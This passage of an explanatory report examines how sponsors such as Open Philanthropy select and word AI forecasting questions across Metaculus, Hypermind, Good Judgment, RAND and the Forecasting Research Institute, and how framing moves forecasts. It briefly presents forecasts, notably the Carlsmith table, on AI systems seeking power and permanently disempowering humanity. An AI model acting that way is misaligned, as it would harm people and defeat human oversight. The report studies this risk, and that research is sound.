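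The forecasts were not very accurate. Their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. A score of zero is as good as chance, and about 70% of the forecasts beat that. Forecasters who expected too much progress usually missed by a wide margin, with the true answer falling in the bottom tenth of their range more often than between there and the middle. Accuracy was no better on questions with more forecasters, and no worse on questions that took about two years to resolve than on those that took less than one.

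Prieto thought the questions might have been harder than usual, or that forecasters might have put less effort into them despite the prize money. The ranges the question writers set could also explain some of the gap. The smaller series with AI safety experts averaged 1.766, but on only 11 numerical questions.

His findings are somewhat more credible because he worked for Open Philanthropy and they don't make the forecasts it paid for look good, though he warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked them. They show no sign that Open Philanthropy's money made the forecasts more alarming. If its worries had influenced forecasters, they would likely have overestimated AI progress on benchmarks, but they underestimated it.

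### AI kept beating the forecasts

Since 2021, AI has repeatedly done better on tests than forecasters expected. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid Hypermind for forecasts about four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. In the first year, AI did far better than almost any of Hypermind's forecasters had thought likely.

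Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared forecasts of MATH and MMLU for the second year. He ranked Metaculus first, roughly level with himself, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's existential risk tournament. Hypermind came last. Metaculus's users did well on questions that someone else had chosen, though two benchmarks are a small sample.

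More questions from the existential risk tournament have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the 2022 forecasts with what AI had achieved by 2025 on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to what happened, and AI experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity was more expensive than they expected, and machines captured less carbon dioxide from the air, so the forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology.

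The AI Digest survey of 421 people for 2025 had more mixed results. Epoch AI wrote that its questions tracked "something akin to an 'AI 2027 worldview'", and three quarters of the respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to something like extinction. This group was more likely than most to overestimate AI, but its forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, too low for a test of hacking skills, and slightly too high for a test of software repair.

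In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had also been too cautious, and the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who writes about AI and had thought himself more bullish than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a famous problem by the end of 2027.

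| What forecasters had to predict | Forecast | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It did | Forecasting Research Institute |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Hacking test (Cybench), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Software repair test (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
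| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem, 2025 | 2% | 0.625% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd's own) | 94% by September | Todd |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July | Todd |

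Most of these forecasts come from surveys and panels outside Metaculus, but its own questions include similar misses, such as a median date for the programming olympiad that was too late. If safety-minded sponsors' money had inflated forecasts of AI's abilities, most of the errors should have been overestimates. The misses are therefore fairly strong evidence against this cruder version of the critics' charge.

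It is weaker evidence about AI's effects on society, where forecasters' errors have been less consistent. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth by now. The AI Digest's respondents expected more than three times as much public concern about technology as there turned out to be. They may have assumed other people shared their worries, a mistake one would expect from a like-minded crowd. But this was only one question, and Epoch AI suspects many people just picked a round number.

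The record of underestimation also depends on which forecasts are collected. An anonymous website, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), collects what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of them, and only one had come true. The four failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. These results suggest that forecasters keep overestimating AI, the opposite of what Todd's suggest. The two could differ even if every prediction was graded fairly, because Todd relied mostly on surveys and panels while the website selected loud public claims.

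### What accuracy can show about selection

A platform's accuracy on questions about next year's benchmarks may not be a good reason to trust its forecasts of catastrophe. The best test so far is the existential risk tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved with their views on long-term risks, and found almost no correlation. Superforecasters and experts scored about equally well on the short-term questions, although the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

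The AI Digest survey had a similar result. People who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 predicted a year of benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later, partly because the two groups disagreed about how much benchmarks matter as well as how fast scores would rise. Metaculus acknowledged in its 2023 analysis that a good record across all its AI questions doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular one.

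A sponsor could therefore commission a hundred short-term questions, publish an excellent record on them, and include a single question about human extinction in the same set. Readers would probably trust the extinction forecast more than that record justifies, even though every score was correct and nobody had cheated.

Accuracy could still help detect some kinds of influence. Somebody could match commissioned questions with unpaid ones on the same kind of subject, such as benchmark scores a year ahead, and check whether the forecasts erred in different directions. If forecasters consistently expected more danger than occurred on the sponsored questions but not on the others, the sponsor's framing or the crowd it attracted would be a plausible cause. Prieto's comparison with the rest of Metaculus can't show this, because the other questions covered subjects as different as elections and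 epidemics.

Even a perfect match would test only the questions that both groups had asked. The 2019 tournament had no questions about discrimination or privacy, so there were no forecasts on those topics to score. The question proposals that Metaculus rejected would be better evidence of whether a sponsor's priorities kept such questions off the site.

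## How far can wording and choice of milestone move a forecast?

Rewording a question about AI can move the answer by decades, or by a factor of several hundred thousand. Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys, whose respondents usually aren't scored publicly. On Metaculus, people forecast under detailed criteria and can lose points for misreading them, so the effects may be smaller there. None of the studies shows a sponsor choosing a wording to get the answer it wanted.

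### A year or a probability

Researchers can ask about timing by naming a year and requesting a probability, or by naming a probability and requesting a year. AI researchers' answers to the two versions don't match, though they would if the respondents had settled beliefs.

AI Impacts tested this in its 2023 survey, whose extinction figures drew much criticism. It asked half the respondents how likely a milestone was by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked the other half when the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

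One set of questions was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged curve reached 50% after 17 years (about 2040, counting from 2023) for people given fixed probabilities and asked for years, but after 34 years (about 2057) for people given fixed years and asked for probabilities.

The effect of question wording on AI forecasts is well established. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that wording affected answers to every prediction question in the 2016 survey, and that it also had an effect in pilot studies. In a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022), timelines were 57% shorter when questions gave fixed probabilities and asked for years.

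Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts weighted them equally to get its published date of 2047. With only one format, it would have reported a date about seven years earlier or ten years later, and readers could not have known that the format had affected it. AI Impacts had taken money from funders worried about AI risk, but it assigned the formats at random and published both results. A group trying to make AI look imminent could have used only fixed probabilities, the format that gave the earlier date.

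Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" made an even bigger difference. In forecasts from 774 people, the chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than for every task. This surprised Grace and colleagues, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had also produced a gap of more than 60 years.

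This wasn't a clean test of wording, though. Before answering, people in the occupations group thought about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Only the tasks group was told to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Some people may also have imagined employers replacing their staff, although both definitions were about what machines could do.

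Wording seems to distort dates more than trends. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. Even the 2023 fixed-years answer of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37. A funder can therefore more safely quote a change between two identical surveys than a date from either one.

### 5% or 1 in 15 million

The largest effect appeared in a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its existential risk tournament. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the survey in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The institute recruited several hundred college graduates, mostly from the US and Britain, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. These respondents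 were separate from the tournament's superforecasters and experts.

When respondents answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities and asked them to answer as odds. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, and the median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

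The institute had changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one critic blamed the format, arguing that people meet odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another reader thought the examples mattered more and offered to bet on it. Karger's follow-up gives the second view some support. When the institute removed the least likely example, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything they had been shown.

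Examples can also make a forecast better. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure of around 1 in 50,000. But extinction forecasts can't be checked against a known figure, so the experiment can't show whether 5% or 1 in 15 million was the better forecast.

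The public's original 5% was between the tournament's estimates of 1% from superforecasters and 6% from experts, so it is reasonable to ask whether those estimates would also have fallen sharply. As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the experiment on either group.

On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus accepts no forecast below 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Somebody who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in 15 million has to enter a number 15,000 times higher. A sponsor could then quote the result as a 1-in-1,000 risk, even though many of the forecasters might only have meant to enter the lowest number the site allows.

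### Extinction or a wider disaster

The choice of outcome and deadline can also affect how much people appear to disagree. At the tournament, experts thought extinction by 2100 was six times as likely as superforecasters did. But they thought a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period was only about twice as likely, at 20% compared with the superforecasters' 9%.

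The institute saw a more extreme example when it brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The institute then asked about the next 1,000 years and included other terrible outcomes, such as AI halving the population or causing a large drop in wellbeing. The worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%.

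A sponsor could use the first question to show that informed people disagree completely about AI risk, or the second to show that even the sceptics are worried. Either result would accurately report what these 22 people thought, but the second is less useful for deciding what to do this decade, because much of the disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous.

### A panel predicting its own verdict

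The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey by the institute, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average expert on the 339-member panel gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, and a 28% chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels". Within days, a dispute on the EA Forum showed that the panel had answered a rather different question from the one these figures suggest.

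Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to the scenarios, which let panelists choose only slow, moderate or rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and write songs as good as a major label's. Robots could unload a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thought this was close to human-level AI, and that making it the lowest option would raise people's expectations.

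Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute that year, defended the question. He pointed out that panelists were choosing the scenario that *best matched* events, so someone who expected no progress could still choose "slow". He also argued that if most respondents had found the slow scenario wildly ambitious, their answers would have shown it. Bouchard replied, correctly, that nobody can detect the effect of wording from one version of a question, since a defender could explain away any result. Tereick accepted that the institute could have phrased the question better, perhaps by adding an option for progress slower than all three scenarios. He had discussed the panel with the institute several times, but nothing in the exchange suggests that he influenced the wording.

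Bouchard was less convincing about how ambitious the slow scenario was. She put the chance of AI reaching it by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%. By May 2026, an Anthropic model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with 80% success. The robots may take longer, but her figure already looks much too low for the software. In 2025, some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. People who read the same description so differently could mean quite different things by the same answer.

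The reporting was a clearer mistake. Murphy and colleagues had left out the words "best matching", and "plateau" was a poor description of a scenario that included new abilities. More importantly, the panel had forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, not the probability of that progress. As Bouchard put it, a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election.

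A blogger called titotal worked through the difference. To adapt one of titotal's examples, suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The institute scored answers by squared error, so this average is the best answer. If it had used absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the two results. The expert's belief about AI is 23% throughout. An outsider who saw only the 36% couldn't work out the 23% without knowing how far the expert trusted the panel.

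Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, quickly agreed to restore "best matching", and by 2 December the report stated that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't fully settle what the number means, because nobody knows which question the respondents thought they were answering. A footnote in the report had described a third version of the question, which asked about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

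Karger objected that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the error did not affect them much. That is fair, since the error concerned one question out of 18. But that question was one of the few about AI progress in general, and the institute had used it to promote the report.

The institute asked about the panel's verdict because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, which would leave no agreed answer for scoring a direct question. But this wording made the question harder to understand. Titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of rapid progress and adding separate questions that the institute could score.

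### Would practised forecasters do better?

One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity under its announcement of the tournament results, expected the switch to odds to affect superforecasters and experts less than the public. Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, and most of the experts already had views on the risks. The critic who had blamed percentages agreed, but pointed out that a 1,000-fold drop in these groups' estimates would be much smaller than the public's drop and would still transform them. Neither had any data on superforecasters or experts.

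The little evidence available suggests that experience with numbers or forecasting doesn't reliably protect people from the effects of a question's wording or format. AI researchers are comfortable with numbers, yet their timelines doubled when AI Impacts changed the format. David Mathers, a superforecaster who answered the LEAP question, later admitted that he had misread it as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. He had been telling Bouchard to change her mind because of the result, and he largely withdrew that advice. One person's mistake is weak evidence about superforecasters in general, but it shows that an experienced forecaster can misread a confusing question.

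More evidence may come from experiments using questions with known answers, such as how many people die from lightning. Karger said that in an early study of a few hundred people, some formats produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. Murphy said LEAP would include tests of framing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still listed framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys in April 2026.

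There seems to be no published experiment in which a scored platform randomly assigned forecasters different wordings. Metaculus has some protection that a survey lacks, because users can point out ambiguities before a question opens and forecasters who misread the criteria tend to lose points. But that penalty matters little when a question may not resolve for decades.

Bouchard tried to use Metaculus to check the LEAP scenarios. In December 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, later than the dishwasher-loading robot in the slow scenario. But the Metaculus question had extra conditions, which could account for the later date. To compare the two, a reader would have to know how much each condition pushed back the forecast.

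### What counts as AGI

Precise criteria help forecasters to agree on what they are predicting, but a reader who sees only the title can still misunderstand the result. Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI is a good example. To count, a single system must be able to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which it has to seem human, of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize for chatbots
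- score at least 90% on a test of working out what the pronouns in a sentence refer to
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten past papers
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

It must also be integrated enough to explain its answers, for example, so that nobody can simply bundle four specialised programs together.

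Most people who hear that AGI is coming probably imagine a machine that could do their job. None of these tests measures whether a system can hold a job, make a scientific discovery or escape human control, and the question's text describes them as easy for a typical college-educated person. The criteria are also oddly strict in one respect, because a model trained on dozens of SAT papers could get every question right and still not qualify. The forecast date could therefore come well before AI transforms the economy, or be delayed by a condition that has little to do with ability.

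Aguirre observed that the predicted date influences what people in AI safety think about. Changing one exam condition might move that date without any change in how dangerous AI is likely to be. A sponsor could also mislead people by quoting the date for an existing milestone and leaving out its criteria.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding definition of AGI in a later LEAP survey. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform nine in ten professionals at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post gives a different definition, under which AI must beat the *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

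This time the institute did ask for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%, and the median date, if the panel did agree by 2100, was 2050. The institute's headline gave 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI, again leaving out the panel's vote, and also leaving out that the date assumed the panel would agree by 2100. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of the panel agreeing by 2050 at only 40%, half of 80%.

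| Milestone | Who forecast it | Date for a 50% chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
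| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Superforecasters, 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The dates don't follow the difficulty of the milestones. Beating most professionals at office work, for up to five times the cost, should come sooner than doing every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Yet the AI researchers' date for every task is three years earlier than the LEAP experts' date for the easier standard. The gap could come from the people, since the LEAP experts include economists and policy specialists, or from the question, since their version also required a commercial product and a majority of the panel. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

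## How do sponsors choose AI questions on other platforms?

Open Philanthropy also paid for AI forecasts at Hypermind and Good Judgment, helped start a forecasting platform for US officials, and awarded more than $10 million to the Forecasting Research Institute. The questions it funded varied considerably between organisations. US government agencies and betting exchanges have their own, different reasons for choosing questions.

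### Hypermind

Hypermind runs prediction markets for think tanks, large companies and governments. In March 2021 Open Philanthropy gave it a $121,124 contract to work with Metaculus on an AI forecasting tournament, according to Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*. The four themes Open Philanthropy listed match the groups Prieto later sorted Metaculus's questions into, so Open Philanthropy was paying two crowds to forecast the same subjects.

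Hypermind's public contest had 26 questions about AI progress up to 2023 and almost €6,000 in prizes. ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023* named Open Philanthropy as the funder but didn't mention its concern about AI risk. In ActuIA's *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*, Hypermind's co-founder, Emile Servan-Schreiber, justified the contest by saying that governments needed more reliable forecasts because predictions about AI were so often fanciful. In his view, sceptics who said AI would never do something were always wrong, and enthusiasts were usually far too optimistic about dates. His reasoning doesn't depend on a concern about catastrophe, but Open Philanthropy filed the contract under potential risks from advanced AI.

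The same month, Open Philanthropy awarded Hypermind another $147,180 for "forecasts on AI development". Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* doesn't list the subjects, but explains that the funder publishes pages for contracts of this kind only occasionally. The public record of commissioned AI questions is therefore probably incomplete for both Metaculus and Hypermind.

Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasting questions about benchmarks from Hypermind, and he later said that Open Philanthropy had funded them. Somebody had searched Open Philanthropy's AI grants for his name and university and found nothing, which Steinhardt guessed was because the money went straight to Hypermind. He also guessed that the funding's main effect was that he used Hypermind's forecasters instead of Good Judgment's, which would mean that it had less influence on the questions.

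The choice of platform can affect forecasts even if the wording of the questions stays the same. One entrant in the contest that included Steinhardt's questions complained that Hypermind limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, and that this made his forecasts and the crowd's much too narrow. The forecasters who badly underestimated AI's first-year progress may therefore have been less confident than their published forecasts suggested.

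### Good Judgment

Open Philanthropy was much more specific with Good Judgment. It paid $231,000 for superforecasters to review a report on AI risk by Joe Carlsmith, one of its own research analysts, and make their own predictions on its questions. Open Philanthropy also commissioned forecasts of when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause human extinction or permanently limit humanity's potential. The FTX Future Fund had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over after FTX collapsed.

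Carlsmith had divided the risk into six steps, with the probability of each conditional on the earlier ones happening. He published both sets of probabilities in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
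| Safe versions are much harder to build than ones that only look safe | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for each step multiply to about 5%. The superforecasters' median probabilities multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%, because the median of individual totals can differ from the product of the median answers to each step. On a separate question, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. A campaigner could cite 0.2%, 1% or 6% from the same project.

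The survey also mentioned the worry that dividing a risk into steps makes it look too small, then asked whether each reviewer's direct estimate would differ from the one obtained by multiplying the steps' probabilities, and in which direction. Reviewers could answer either way, but the introduction slightly encouraged a higher number. Even so, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk was only a fifth of the sponsor's analyst's own.

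Carlsmith disclosed his employer's funding and linked to the individual reviews. He also listed small changes he made to the public spreadsheet after talking to Good Judgment, such as replacing some forecasts of 0.01% with looser answers that better matched what the reviewer had written. The superforecasters' answers made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he didn't move far towards theirs. He was unsure how much to trust them on such distant questions, and he thought the last step was largely a matter of ethics. A sponsor can therefore choose the questions and publish an unwelcome answer without being much influenced by it.

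Good Judgment's public site, Good Judgment Open, also has AI questions with much shorter horizons. In *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025), forecasters had about three and a half months to predict the winner of a contest, whose leaderboard would settle the answer. The site could score those forecasts almost immediately, whereas most of the forecasts Open Philanthropy bought from the same company can't be scored for decades, if ever.

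### INFER and RAND

The US government's forecasting platform began as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its successor, INFER, started in 2022 under a University of Maryland laboratory that works on intelligence and security, with seed funding from Open Philanthropy. RAND took over INFER in February 2024 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) and renamed it. RAND has also received money from Open Philanthropy, so the platform was never entirely independent of safety-oriented philanthropy.

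INFER's clients, however, were officials in US intelligence agencies, the Departments of Defense and State, and elsewhere, and it hoped to give them early warning of threats. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, INFER chose its topics with "various stakeholders in the U.S. Government". The AI topic was competitiveness, meaning which countries would lead in AI research, microelectronics and software, and which would keep the skilled people they needed. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, describes INFER's AI questions as being about short-term technological progress.

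*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) gives the clearest account of how sponsors choose questions at RAND. RAND's research teams and their government clients brought problems to the platform, and its 50 best forecasters focused each month on the clients' priorities. One team was studying whether China could make its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips, and how US export controls were affecting its plans. A researcher on that team said the forecasts would inform proposals for "U.S. leadership in AI".

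A few months earlier, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had supplied Metaculus with questions on much the same subject for a different reason. RAND's clients also found the subject useful, so Metaculus might have asked about Chinese chips even without a sponsor worried about catastrophe.

RAND disclosed less about its government clients than Open Philanthropy did about its contracts with Hypermind and Good Judgment. One "U.S. government stakeholder" commissioned forecasts on several conflicts, economic crises and China's AI technology, but the overview doesn't name the agency. Although an agency can have good security reasons for staying anonymous, outsiders then can't check whether the questions served its budget or favoured policy.

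RAND has since closed the platform, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative keeps an archive of its scored questions. Over seven seasons, the platform published 409 questions on all subjects and scored 298 of them. Someone could classify the archived AI questions by subject and compare them with Metaculus's.

### The existential risk tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is a good test of whether asking people about catastrophe produces frightening forecasts. From June to October, 169 people forecast long-term dangers and dozens of nearer events. They worked first alone and then in teams, trying to persuade one another. The institute rewarded both accuracy and good arguments.

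Open Philanthropy's two general grants to the institute totalled $10.08 million over three years, almost as much as its three platform grants to Metaculus. The tournament had other funders too, and the institute later did research that Coefficient Giving commissioned to guide its own grants. (The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is one of the institute's more recent projects.)

Three people involved in the institute's work had thought hard about which questions to use. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to the subject because forecasters wait so long for feedback and have few good short-term signs of what will happen in the long run. The paper's subtitle lists better questions as well as better forecasts.

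The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. On experts' advice, it left out catastrophic risk from climate change because the harm would come too slowly to meet the definition. A definition based on total deaths over a century might have included it.

Funders' concerns kept another question out of the main tournament. In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar discloses that the tournament had no question on catastrophic risk from engineered or natural pathogens "because of concerns among our funders about information hazards". An information hazard is a danger from spreading true information, such as a discussion that gives someone an idea for a weapon. The institute instead asked the question in a one-off survey after the tournament, and most participants answered it.

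Nothing in Metaculus's public record shows a funder keeping a question off a list in this way. The reason for the change was defensible, and the institute disclosed it. The change also reduced the number of questions about catastrophe, the reverse of what the funders' critics would expect. But it made the comparison between AI and pandemics less reliable, because participants debated AI for months, while their estimates for engineered pathogens came from a survey with no debate. One biology expert who took part said the policy on hazardous information was partly why he couldn't convince the superforecasters that biological risks were higher than they thought.

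### Did it work like a push poll?

One participant wrote in an online discussion of the results that the tournament "felt a bit like a push poll", a survey whose questions are meant to change respondents' minds. He was sceptical of existential risk in general and grew tired of rewording the same doubt for question after question. He thought the design encouraged him to worry, because it presented about 60 ways the world might end without first arguing that any of them was plausible.

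This is a fair description of how agenda-setting might feel to the person answering. Someone who spends a week on questions about extinction could easily conclude that serious people expect it. But he exaggerated about the list, since many of the questions were about ordinary events in the next few years, and 38 had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. He also left during the second stage, described his memory as groggy, and admitted he had been sceptical of such tournaments beforehand.

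If the questions pushed people, they didn't push superforecasters very far. Hadshar gives these medians for the two groups.

| AI causes a catastrophe by | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' figure for 2100 was more than five times the superforecasters', and the choice of questions can't explain the gap because both groups answered the same ones. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. At the time, Metaculus users put the chance that an AI failure would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 3.99%, closer to the superforecasters' figure than to the experts'.

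Months of discussion also didn't make people more alarmed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the questions could have affected people as soon as they read them. To measure that, the institute would have needed another group that forecast AI risk without seeing the rest of the list. The superforecasters' 2.13% might have been even lower in such a group, but the list's focus on risk didn't force high answers.

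### Who took part, and what else they answered

Recruitment may partly explain the experts' higher figure. About 42% of experts in the tournament as a whole had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to a passage from the report quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One reader there calculated that 51% of experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Even if every question is neutral, being asked to spend months on existential risk probably appeals most to people who already take it seriously.

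Since nobody could score forecasts for 2050 or 2100 in time to pay a prize, the institute used "reciprocal scoring" for all forecasts beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored better if those predictions were accurate. Hadshar reports that the best fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters.

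This is weak evidence that the best forecasters are the least worried, because the method scores people on how well they know what a group believes. Someone who knows this would score well even if the whole group was wrong. Superforecasters beat the experts mainly by predicting the views of other superforecasters, many of whom know one another and have discussed forecasts together for years.

Adding a condition raised the numbers again. Among the superforecasters who answered the survey after the tournament, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%. It rose to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, and to 3% when they also had until 2200. For the experts, the same changes took the median from 2% to 6% and then 7%. (The later questions didn't define extinction as precisely, so some of the difference may come from that.)

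In the same survey, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among efforts to avoid existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, a result that a safety-oriented philanthropy would like much better than 2.13%. Superforecasters made AI their first choice for extra money even though they thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely. But the question assumed that the money would go to existential risk, so the answers don't show whether superforecasters would rather have spent it on discrimination or privacy.

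Open Philanthropy had a more direct role in choosing people for the institute's later eight-week discussion between 22 sceptical and worried participants. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* discloses that Open Philanthropy paid for the project and that its staff helped to recommend the worried participants. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

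The institute also consulted people worried about AI on how to define "existential catastrophe". It chose extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy or population stayed tiny for at least a million years. It had considered including a permanent dystopia but couldn't find workable criteria. Leaving that out probably lowered the estimates, because a world in which AI takes control but keeps billions of people alive wouldn't count. The institute seems to have given more weight to making the question checkable than to the sponsor's broader idea of what could go wrong.

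### Manifold

On Manifold, any user can write a question, and that user normally decides how it resolves. Anyone can also subsidise a question to attract traders. A sponsor therefore doesn't need a contract with the company, and could ask about AI in welfare offices as easily as about AI takeover.

Manifold's looser rules allow questions that Metaculus would probably reject. Arb Research's *Long list of AI questions*, an online version of the list it wrote for Open Philanthropy, recommends Manifold for more of them because of its "anything goes" approach. A user can ask whether an AI has "its own goals", and traders can bet on how the question's author will interpret the phrase, so the price partly reflects their opinion of the author. A sponsor who wrote and resolved a question would have more control on Manifold than Metaculus normally allows, though traders could see who controlled the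 question and decline to bet.

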